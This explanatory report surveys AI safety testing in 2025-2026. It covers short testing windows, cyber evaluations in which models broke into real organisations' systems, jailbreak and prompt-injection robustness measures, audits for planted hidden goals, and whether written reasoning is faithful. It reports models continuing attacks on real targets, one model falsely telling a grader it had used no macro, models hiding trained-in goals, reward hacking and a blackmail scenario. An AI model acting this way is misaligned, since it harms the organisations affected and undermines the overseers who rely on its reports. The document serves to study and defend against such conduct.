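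Even with safeguards against misuse, a model might cause harm on its own initiative. To assess that risk, a developer needs evidence about what the model tends to do and whether anyone would catch it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong *covert* capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It also argues that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe. The argument still relies partly on what the models cannot do, but it now concerns their ability to hide an attack more than their ability to carry one out.

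These replacements are harder to establish than the original argument. If a model cannot write an attack, it will fail no matter who asks, but a safeguard has to withstand every user who tries to get around it.

### How long testers get

Outside testers often do this work in a few days. The blogger miclchen collected the publicly documented times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results.

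| Model | Tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The list may not be typical, since many companies do not disclose testing times. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. None of the five tests lasted that long. METR needs at least one to two weeks just to measure a time horizon, because it has to set up access, fix broken tasks and check for cheating.

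Even the documented times can overstate how long testers had with the right model. METR received its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally start again. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

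### When the tests reached real systems

Testers often switch off the safeguards that apply to ordinary users to find out what a model can do. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that models being tested had acted on systems outside the test.

| Who ran the test | Models | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Several OpenAI models | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and four unnamed services |
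| Irregular, a security testing company | Three Claude models | Three organisations, including a security company |
| Irregular | OpenAI models | The owner of a website |
| UK AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Outside internet services |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and Forlini (2026) later reported the four further victims in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the website case and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 events that the UK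 institute had identified.

The tests were meant to measure ability, but they also produced evidence about what the models tend to do. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack, while an unreleased research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incidents.

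For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, when the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly and extended automated monitoring to all evaluations in which its strongest models use tools. If the monitor reports a probable serious breach, staff are expected to stop the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

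Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts. It also asked outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate their environments from the internet by default, check the isolation before every evaluation, and tell the model exactly which systems it may attack.

A sealed environment can make the measurement less accurate. The UK institute had left internet access on so that the models could download tools, as a real attacker would. Without those tools, a model may fail at an attack it could carry out in the real world, and the testers may wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. Anthropic still allows internet access for some tests. Before allowing it for an unreleased model, Anthropic works with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

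## Robust: expert attempts to defeat a model's safeguards

The Future of Life Institute wanted robust systems to perform reliably in unexpected circumstances. A deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave is one such circumstance. When a developer relies on safeguards to release a model with dangerous abilities, the decision is only as sound as those safeguards.

A *jailbreak* is a way to get past a model's safeguards and obtain help its developer has forbidden. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that looks for jailbreaks in leading companies' models, usually with the companies' cooperation.

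### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for a *universal jailbreak*, which works across a range of forbidden requests. Xander Davies of AISI explained in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model. An attacker therefore needs a method that works repeatedly.

By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But the effort required had changed. AISI measures it in *expert hours to first success*, the time an experienced tester needs to find a universal jailbreak. One leading system took a tester 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and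 required a new attack.

Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than almost anything else. Davies gave two further comparisons, which show how much the result depends on the model and the request.

| What differed | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (two leading systems, six months apart) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
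| Type of request (same model) | About 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Developer (recent models) | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The roughly 40-fold improvement in the first row comes from only two systems, so it is weak evidence of a general trend. The second row shows that a model's biology result can mislead on its own, because the same model's safeguards may fail within minutes when the request is about something else.

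Attack time is also "a pretty rough metric", as Davies put it. It depends on the expert testers' skill, luck and access. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, but a novice who obtained a finished jailbreak from an expert might need almost no time. Attack time also doesn't show whether a novice could use the extracted information. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which makes hours of human work a poorer guide to how hard an attack is.

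### One failure in a thousand tries

Many studies instead report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. It is easy to calculate, but it leaves out how many attempts an attacker will make and how much harm a successful attack would do.

Even a safeguard with an attack success rate of 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000 tries on average, is likely to fail at least once in 1,000 tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that it holds on all of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. After 3,000 tries, that chance is about 95%. To keep the risk over 1,000 tries below 1%, the developer would need a safeguard that fails only about once in 100,000 tries.

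In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* noted that expert red teamers usually tested each scenario only once. A single try would almost certainly miss a flaw that appears once in 1,000 tries. AISI also thought the science of evaluation was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system was safe.

### The public challenges

A small team of experts can also think of only so many attacks. AISI therefore worked with Gray Swan, an AI security company, on a public competition to attack AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions). According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants competed for money to make the agents break their policies. In one successful attack, an assistant looked up another patient's medical records and disclosed them. Gray Swan adds successful attacks to its benchmarks so that later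 models are tested against them.

To check whether more capable models are harder to attack, AISI compared each model's resistance in the competition with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Deliberate work on safeguards mostly explained why some systems were better defended. Robustness can also fall from one version to the next. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else.

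Gray Swan now runs a recurring prompt injection competition, which it built with AISI and its US counterpart, and with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Participants try to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or spending money without permission.

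OpenAI tested its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, on 1,810 attacks from the earlier rounds. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure is more informative than the success rate for single attempts.

How reassuring 8.5% is depends on why the attacks succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6%, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. But if Astra had a serious weakness in 8.5% of the scenarios and none in the others, the figure would stay at 8.5% no matter how many attempts the attacker made. The truth is probably between these two cases, and 15 attempts are too few to predict the success rate after several hundred.

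### Why fixed lists of attacks overstate robustness

The 1,810 attacks also have a weakness as a test, because people wrote them before Astra's release. A developer can prepare a model for known attacks, but real attackers can study the new model and change their approach.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and used considerable computing power to search for ones that worked, which raised the success rate above 90% for most of the defences. Two of the defences had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. In a separate competition with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario,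 while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

A low score against a fixed list of attacks is therefore almost no evidence that a defence will withstand someone who knows about it. Researchers who study image-recognition systems had learned this years earlier, when simple variations on known attacks repeatedly broke defences that had looked strong. The study is less conclusive about commercial products, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, whereas companies combine several. They also asked whether a defence could be broken, not how much a typical attacker would have to spend to break it.

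The pattern has persisted in newer models. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used automated methods to attack Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports that both models resisted most attacks. It also reports that most of the successful attacks were adaptive and that fixed attacks almost always failed.

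The institute first counted an attack as successful when at least two of three AI judges agreed that the model had given harmful help. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a later version of the work that adds Fable 5.1, required at least four of five judges to agree. A stricter rule can lower the attack success rate without any change in the model, so rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

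Fixed lists of attacks can also exaggerate progress. For one of its tests, OpenAI used attacks that other AI models had designed to defeat earlier GPT models, and it acknowledged that this made the earlier models' low scores unsurprising. To make the test harder for Astra, OpenAI took half the attacks from a model that had played no part in Astra's training. It also ran a separate test in which the attacker could respond to Astra's answers, and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt.

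### The price of a jailbreak

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically assembles attacks from known components, then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It measured robustness by estimating how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity.

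| Model (July 2026) | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

An attack that worked in every domain FAR.AI tested cost $58, and one that worked only in cybersecurity cost $24. Someone who wants dangerous help can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so strong safeguards on Fable 5 do little good if Grok 4.5 can provide the same help.

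FAR.AI described the results for the two strongest models as "not a certificate of safety". The estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The definition of a universal jailbreak also excludes narrower attacks, such as a method that works on 70% of requests or one that works only on the most dangerous request.

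### Layers, bans and repairs

Developers reply that a model does not have to be perfect on its own. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. But an attacker also has to get past the other safeguards, avoid losing the account, and use the jailbreak before the company fixes it.

Astra's safeguards work in several stages. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests. Before the launch, OpenAI reported that it refused 91.5% of them on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fast classifiers then check the conversation for dangerous subjects and, for some uses, the model's internal activity for warning signs. If they flag something, a second model examines it and can block the answer. OpenAI may also review, restrict or ban accounts that raise repeated concerns.

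If three layers of safeguards each missed one attack in ten, independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. If they all missed the same attacks, one in ten would still get through. Adding layers therefore helps most when they fail for different reasons, and a developer has to test the whole system to find out whether they do.

Bans help by limiting the number of tries. Suppose the developer of the earlier safeguard, which fails once in 1,000 tries, bans an account after 20 failed attempts. An attacker with one account then has about a 2% chance of success instead of 63%. The benefit disappears if the attacker can obtain 50 accounts, which allow 1,000 tries in total.

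Some evidence suggests that account bans would matter in practice. AISI spent several months in 2025 attacking the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers could read the safety monitors' reasoning, and OpenAI had switched off account bans for them. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated methods and triggered many warnings. OpenAI concluded that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finding one. That is plausible, and it means that AISI's successes overstate what an ordinary user could do, but the test could not measure how well bans work because they were switched off.

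The results for Astra are also encouraging, with some qualifications. Four private firms attacked its safeguards before release, with feedback on which layer had blocked them, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks, and the company added protections against them. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its answers to the rest varied in how dangerous they were. The stricter safeguards also blocked more legitimate work. Astra answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol.

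Developers can fix flaws very quickly. In July 2025, the US testing centre CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. CAISI's complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak that let it use the model to search for software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, the US government barred non-US citizens from using the model. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and argued that it gave no more help than other public models did. It restored access on 1 July, almost three weeks later, after developing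 a new system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. Repair also depends on someone reporting the weakness, which an attacker has good reason not to do.

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about severity, which an attack success rate does not measure. SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from CJS-0 to CJS-4, based partly on how much extra capability a jailbreak gives an attacker. A shared scale would help governments distinguish a minor lapse from one serious enough to justify withdrawing a model, if someone other than the developer can check the rating.

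The developers' reply does not work for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. A user can cheaply undo the training that makes such a model refuse harmful requests, then run it without any monitoring. The developer cannot ban that user or repair copies already downloaded. The reply is reasonable for closed models with the strongest protection, but it supports a weaker claim than that the models are safe. AISI argues that good safeguards can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare.

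### Robustness in ordinary use

A system can also be unreliable when nobody is attacking it. In April 2026, AISI reported that the phrasing of a user's message affects models' *sycophancy*, their tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Language matters too. The chatbots, for example, left voting questions unanswered more often in Spanish. In June, AISI introduced a benchmark in five languages, for both text and speech, to test whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

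Long conversations give a model more chances to fail. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks on 15 models with attacks spread over several messages. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. It rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, while three Amazon models resisted attacks better in the longer conversations. A single-message test can therefore overstate or understate how well a model resists attacks. In the longer conversations, the success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on, and a customer using a product built on the model might not know whether that mode was on.

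When a model can use tools, a misunderstanding can cause immediate harm, even without an attacker. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software, and gave them ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of tasks, compared with 3.4% for Astra. Instructions about when to ask the user for approval reduced these rates to 8.0% and 3.0%. For Astra, they reduced unauthorised payments but not data leaks. At a rate of 3%, an agent that carried out 100 independent tasks would have about a 95% chance of causing at least one unintended outcome. OpenAI made these tasks unusually easy to get wrong, so the rate in everyday work should be lower.

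## Interpretable: can auditors find a goal planted in a model?

When an agent makes an unauthorised payment, its owner can see what happened but usually not why. The pause letter's request for more "interpretable" systems is about this gap, but the word can mean two things. It can mean that someone who studies a model can explain how it reaches its answers. It can also mean that examiners have tools for finding specific problems inside a model, even if nobody understands the rest.

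There is no accepted way to score how understandable a model is. A *neuron* is a small unit of a network, and researchers long thought that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. After ordinary improvements to the design of an image model, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, whereas researchers had earlier found almost none that were. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a count of readable neurons is a poor measure of understanding, because someone could understand every neuron and still miss what the network as a whole can do.

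The auditors' tools are easier to test, because researchers can plant a goal in a model, keep it secret, and see whether the auditors find it.

### A goal learned from a fake paper

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from its *reward model*, a program that rates replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

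The first stage of training used invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences in its replies and to conceal that it was doing so.

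If an auditor asks a model for an omelette recipe and it includes chocolate, the auditor has seen one effect of the planted goal. To identify the goal itself, the auditor has to work out what the chocolate has in common with the missing medical advice.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective without knowing beforehand what the researchers had planted. That is encouraging, but with only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also had something to find, whereas in an ordinary audit nobody knows whether a hidden goal exists. Once participants know the answer, researchers can't repeat the experiment with them.

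### Probes, dictionaries and translations

White-box tools work on *activations*, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a *token* (a word or part of a word). People can't interpret these numbers directly, so each tool has to turn them into something usable.

A *linear probe* tests for one property that the examiner chooses in advance, such as *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task properly). The examiner collects examples of honest work and cheating, records the activations for both, and calculates weights that best separate the two groups. To test a new activation, the probe multiplies each number in it by its weight, adds up the results, and flags cheating if the total passes a threshold. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can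 detect it in real time.

A probe gives a false reading when it responds to something that merely accompanied the property in the examples. If most of the cheating examples involved test files, the probe may flag all work on test files. A probe can also raise more false alarms than correct ones when the property is rare. If 1% of 10,000 runs involve cheating, a probe that catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest runs will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

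A *sparse autoencoder* does not require the examiner to choose a property. Researchers train a second network to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of patterns, called *features*, using only a few at a time:

activation ≈ (amount 1 × feature 1) + (amount 2 × feature 2) + …

Nearly all the amounts are zero. To label a feature, researchers look at the passages in which it is most active. If these are all recipes with chocolate, they label it "recipes with chocolate". A dictionary can contain millions of features, too many for people to label, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a system that uses language models to label them.

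A feature's label can give a false reading if it fits the passages someone checked but not the others in which the feature is active. The dictionary may also have no feature for the concept that matters, so an auditor who sees nothing suspicious might wrongly conclude that nothing is there.

Researchers may not always need a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

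Other tools turn activations into sentences. *LatentQA* presents one that answers open-ended questions about an activation, whereas an ordinary probe gives only a number or a single word. The examiner still has to think of the right question, and the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such tools, simply rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction.

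Their main method, the *natural language autoencoder*, needs no question. One copy of the model writes a short description of an activation. Another copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction. Since nobody knows what an activation really encodes, the quality of the reconstruction stands in for the accuracy of the text, as Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains. The researchers measure it like this:

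share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 1 is perfect, and these tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could check these claims against the passage, but a description of what the model intends to do is much harder to check.

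One way to check a description of a model's activations is to change the supposed intention and see whether the behaviour changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the description indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both versions back into activations, and pushed the model's activity in the direction of the difference. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the output, though not the whole plan.

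### Repeating the audit with an AI agent

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried their tool on the model with the fake Oxford paper. Their auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. The agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented errors of reward models.

In earlier automated audits, Bricken and colleagues (2025) found that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the fake documents, but failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating text.

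To avoid this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their tools only on general text. The sparse autoencoder then had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the goal behind it, and it did not reliably help agents find that goal. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find it even without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases".

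The results depended heavily on which layer the researchers trained the tool on. With a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not reward models. The researchers knew from earlier work that a layer just before the middle was a better place to look, but an auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers without knowing which to trust.

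A plain text search also worked very well. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often looked up "reward model" and found the fake paper almost immediately. Agents that could search all the data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched that data. An outside auditor might therefore gain as much from seeing the training data as from any white-box tool, at least when the goal comes from documents that state it plainly.

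### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

Testing tools on a single planted goal gives little evidence about which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some models flatter every user, some invent citations about AI safety, some criticise AI regulation only when a specific law comes up, and some are secretly loyal to Russia's interests.

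The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop. One method used examples of replies with the confession removed, and a stronger method also penalised the original confessions. Combining the two ways of planting each behaviour with the two ways of hiding it gave 56 models.

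The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 tool set-ups.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
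| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. They put the model in situations that its secrecy training covered poorly, such as continuing raw text or writing the user's next message. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When the agent had a model with this behaviour write user messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely found the favouritism through ordinary chat alone.

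White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On the models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by about four percentage points. Agents found the behaviour in only 22.2% of runs, averaged over all the tools, on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. No tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points on these models.

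### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Some AuditBench tools revealed useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone, but did not help the agent. One reason is that the agent often didn't use them. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose the first words of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model fixed much of this by writing many varied prompts for the agent.

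A tool can also distract the agent using it. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it did not have, and the agent then spent its time on false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and missed behaviours they would otherwise have found.

An agent can have good evidence and still fail to interpret it correctly. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which were a useful clue, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

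AuditBench defines success leniently, since an agent can be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often an agent would report one in a model that has none. However, a stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, would probably use the same tools better.

### Planted faults and natural ones

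Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Briefly training a model on one behaviour tends to change a small, readable part of it, whereas a goal that developed gradually over the whole of training might be spread much more widely. When a behaviour is planted, auditors can also compare the model with a version that lacks it. Shone and Dunlap developed methods for finding hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. For a natural fault, auditors may have no earlier version known to be free of it.

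One reply is that researchers need a known answer to measure success, and that they can vary the training so the result doesn't depend on a single method of planting. The range from 22.2% to 51.3% in AuditBench shows how much the method can affect the result. Planted behaviours may also be harder to find in one respect, because the researchers trained the models not to confess.

A better reply is that these tools have already helped Anthropic with faults that nobody planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe three, from the audits before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview:

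- **Switching languages:** An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the reply began, as if the user were secretly a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.
- **Ignoring a tool:** Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and a separate method supported this explanation.
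- **Misleading a grader:** Mythos Preview used a macro, a type of shortcut in code, after an instruction not to. It then added a line stating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead it.

The objection still matters because in the first two cases, the auditors had already noticed the strange behaviour and used the tools to explain it. That is useful, but easier than finding a fault that has produced no symptoms. We also can't tell from successful cases how many faults the auditors missed. AuditBench's rates therefore probably overstate how often the same agent would find a subtle goal that arose naturally, and even those rates are low on the hardest models.

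By November 2026, Anthropic was applying interpretability tools to whole sets of test transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the process in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator uses the tools to review each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links the model's recognition that it was being tested to a choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

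cheema objected that the system card gives little idea of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour. The percentages also have no known right answer to check them against, unlike the results of an experiment with a planted goal. They are more useful for comparing models than as an estimate of how often a model really acts on a suspicion.

### Transparent: does the written reasoning give the real reasons?

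Mythos Preview wrote nothing about misleading a grader, so anyone reading only its output would have missed the apparent motive. The letter also asked for "transparent" systems, and one test of transparency is whether a model's chain of thought reveals what drives its answers. This test also bears on interpretability, because the Future of Life Institute took "interpretable" to mean that an opaque model should be able to report the logic behind its output.

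Testers usually add something that might influence the answer to a prompt. If the answer changes and the model does not mention the addition, it has left out a real reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, which it always gave. When they added a line of code indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the internal description so that even numbers brought a penalty, and the model gave odd numbers more often. This is fairly good evidence that the model chose even numbers because of the reward, although small changes to the prompt could alter the result.

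Testers can also compare what a model writes with what its activations suggest. In 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, the same researchers looked for signs that the model recognised a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any sampled token referred to a test.

| Result | Number of evaluations (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Internal signs in more than 5% of transcripts | 10 |
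| Internal signs in more than 5%, but no written mention in any transcript | 7 |
| Written mention in more than 5% of transcripts | 1 |

The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. This suggests a false alarm rate of roughly 4% when nobody is testing the model.

The method can also miss things. In one evaluation where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, it wrote that it suspected a test more often than the internal method detected suspicion, probably because the method sampled only 50 tokens of a very long reply. The model's written replies and the internal method are both incomplete sources, so an auditor who can see both should use both.

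Written reasoning may become less useful as evidence of how models reach their answers as they improve. Models that no longer need to write out the steps to solve a problem can omit them, or write a justification that had no influence on the answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Less revealing written reasoning also weakens other safety checks, including METR's search for sandbagging in what models write.

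### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey gave this decline as one reason when he announced a change in the work of Anthropic's interpretability team on 3 December 2026. He thinks the decline makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's activations directly. The team had mainly tried to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

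Another reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that Anthropic has to explain to the public, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know why a model acted as it did, and its activations may contain evidence missing from its written reasoning. The team also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

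Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. Cammarata's essay, by contrast, argues that the prospects for understanding whole networks are much better than researchers had feared.

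## Aligned: testing for covert misbehaviour in models that notice tests

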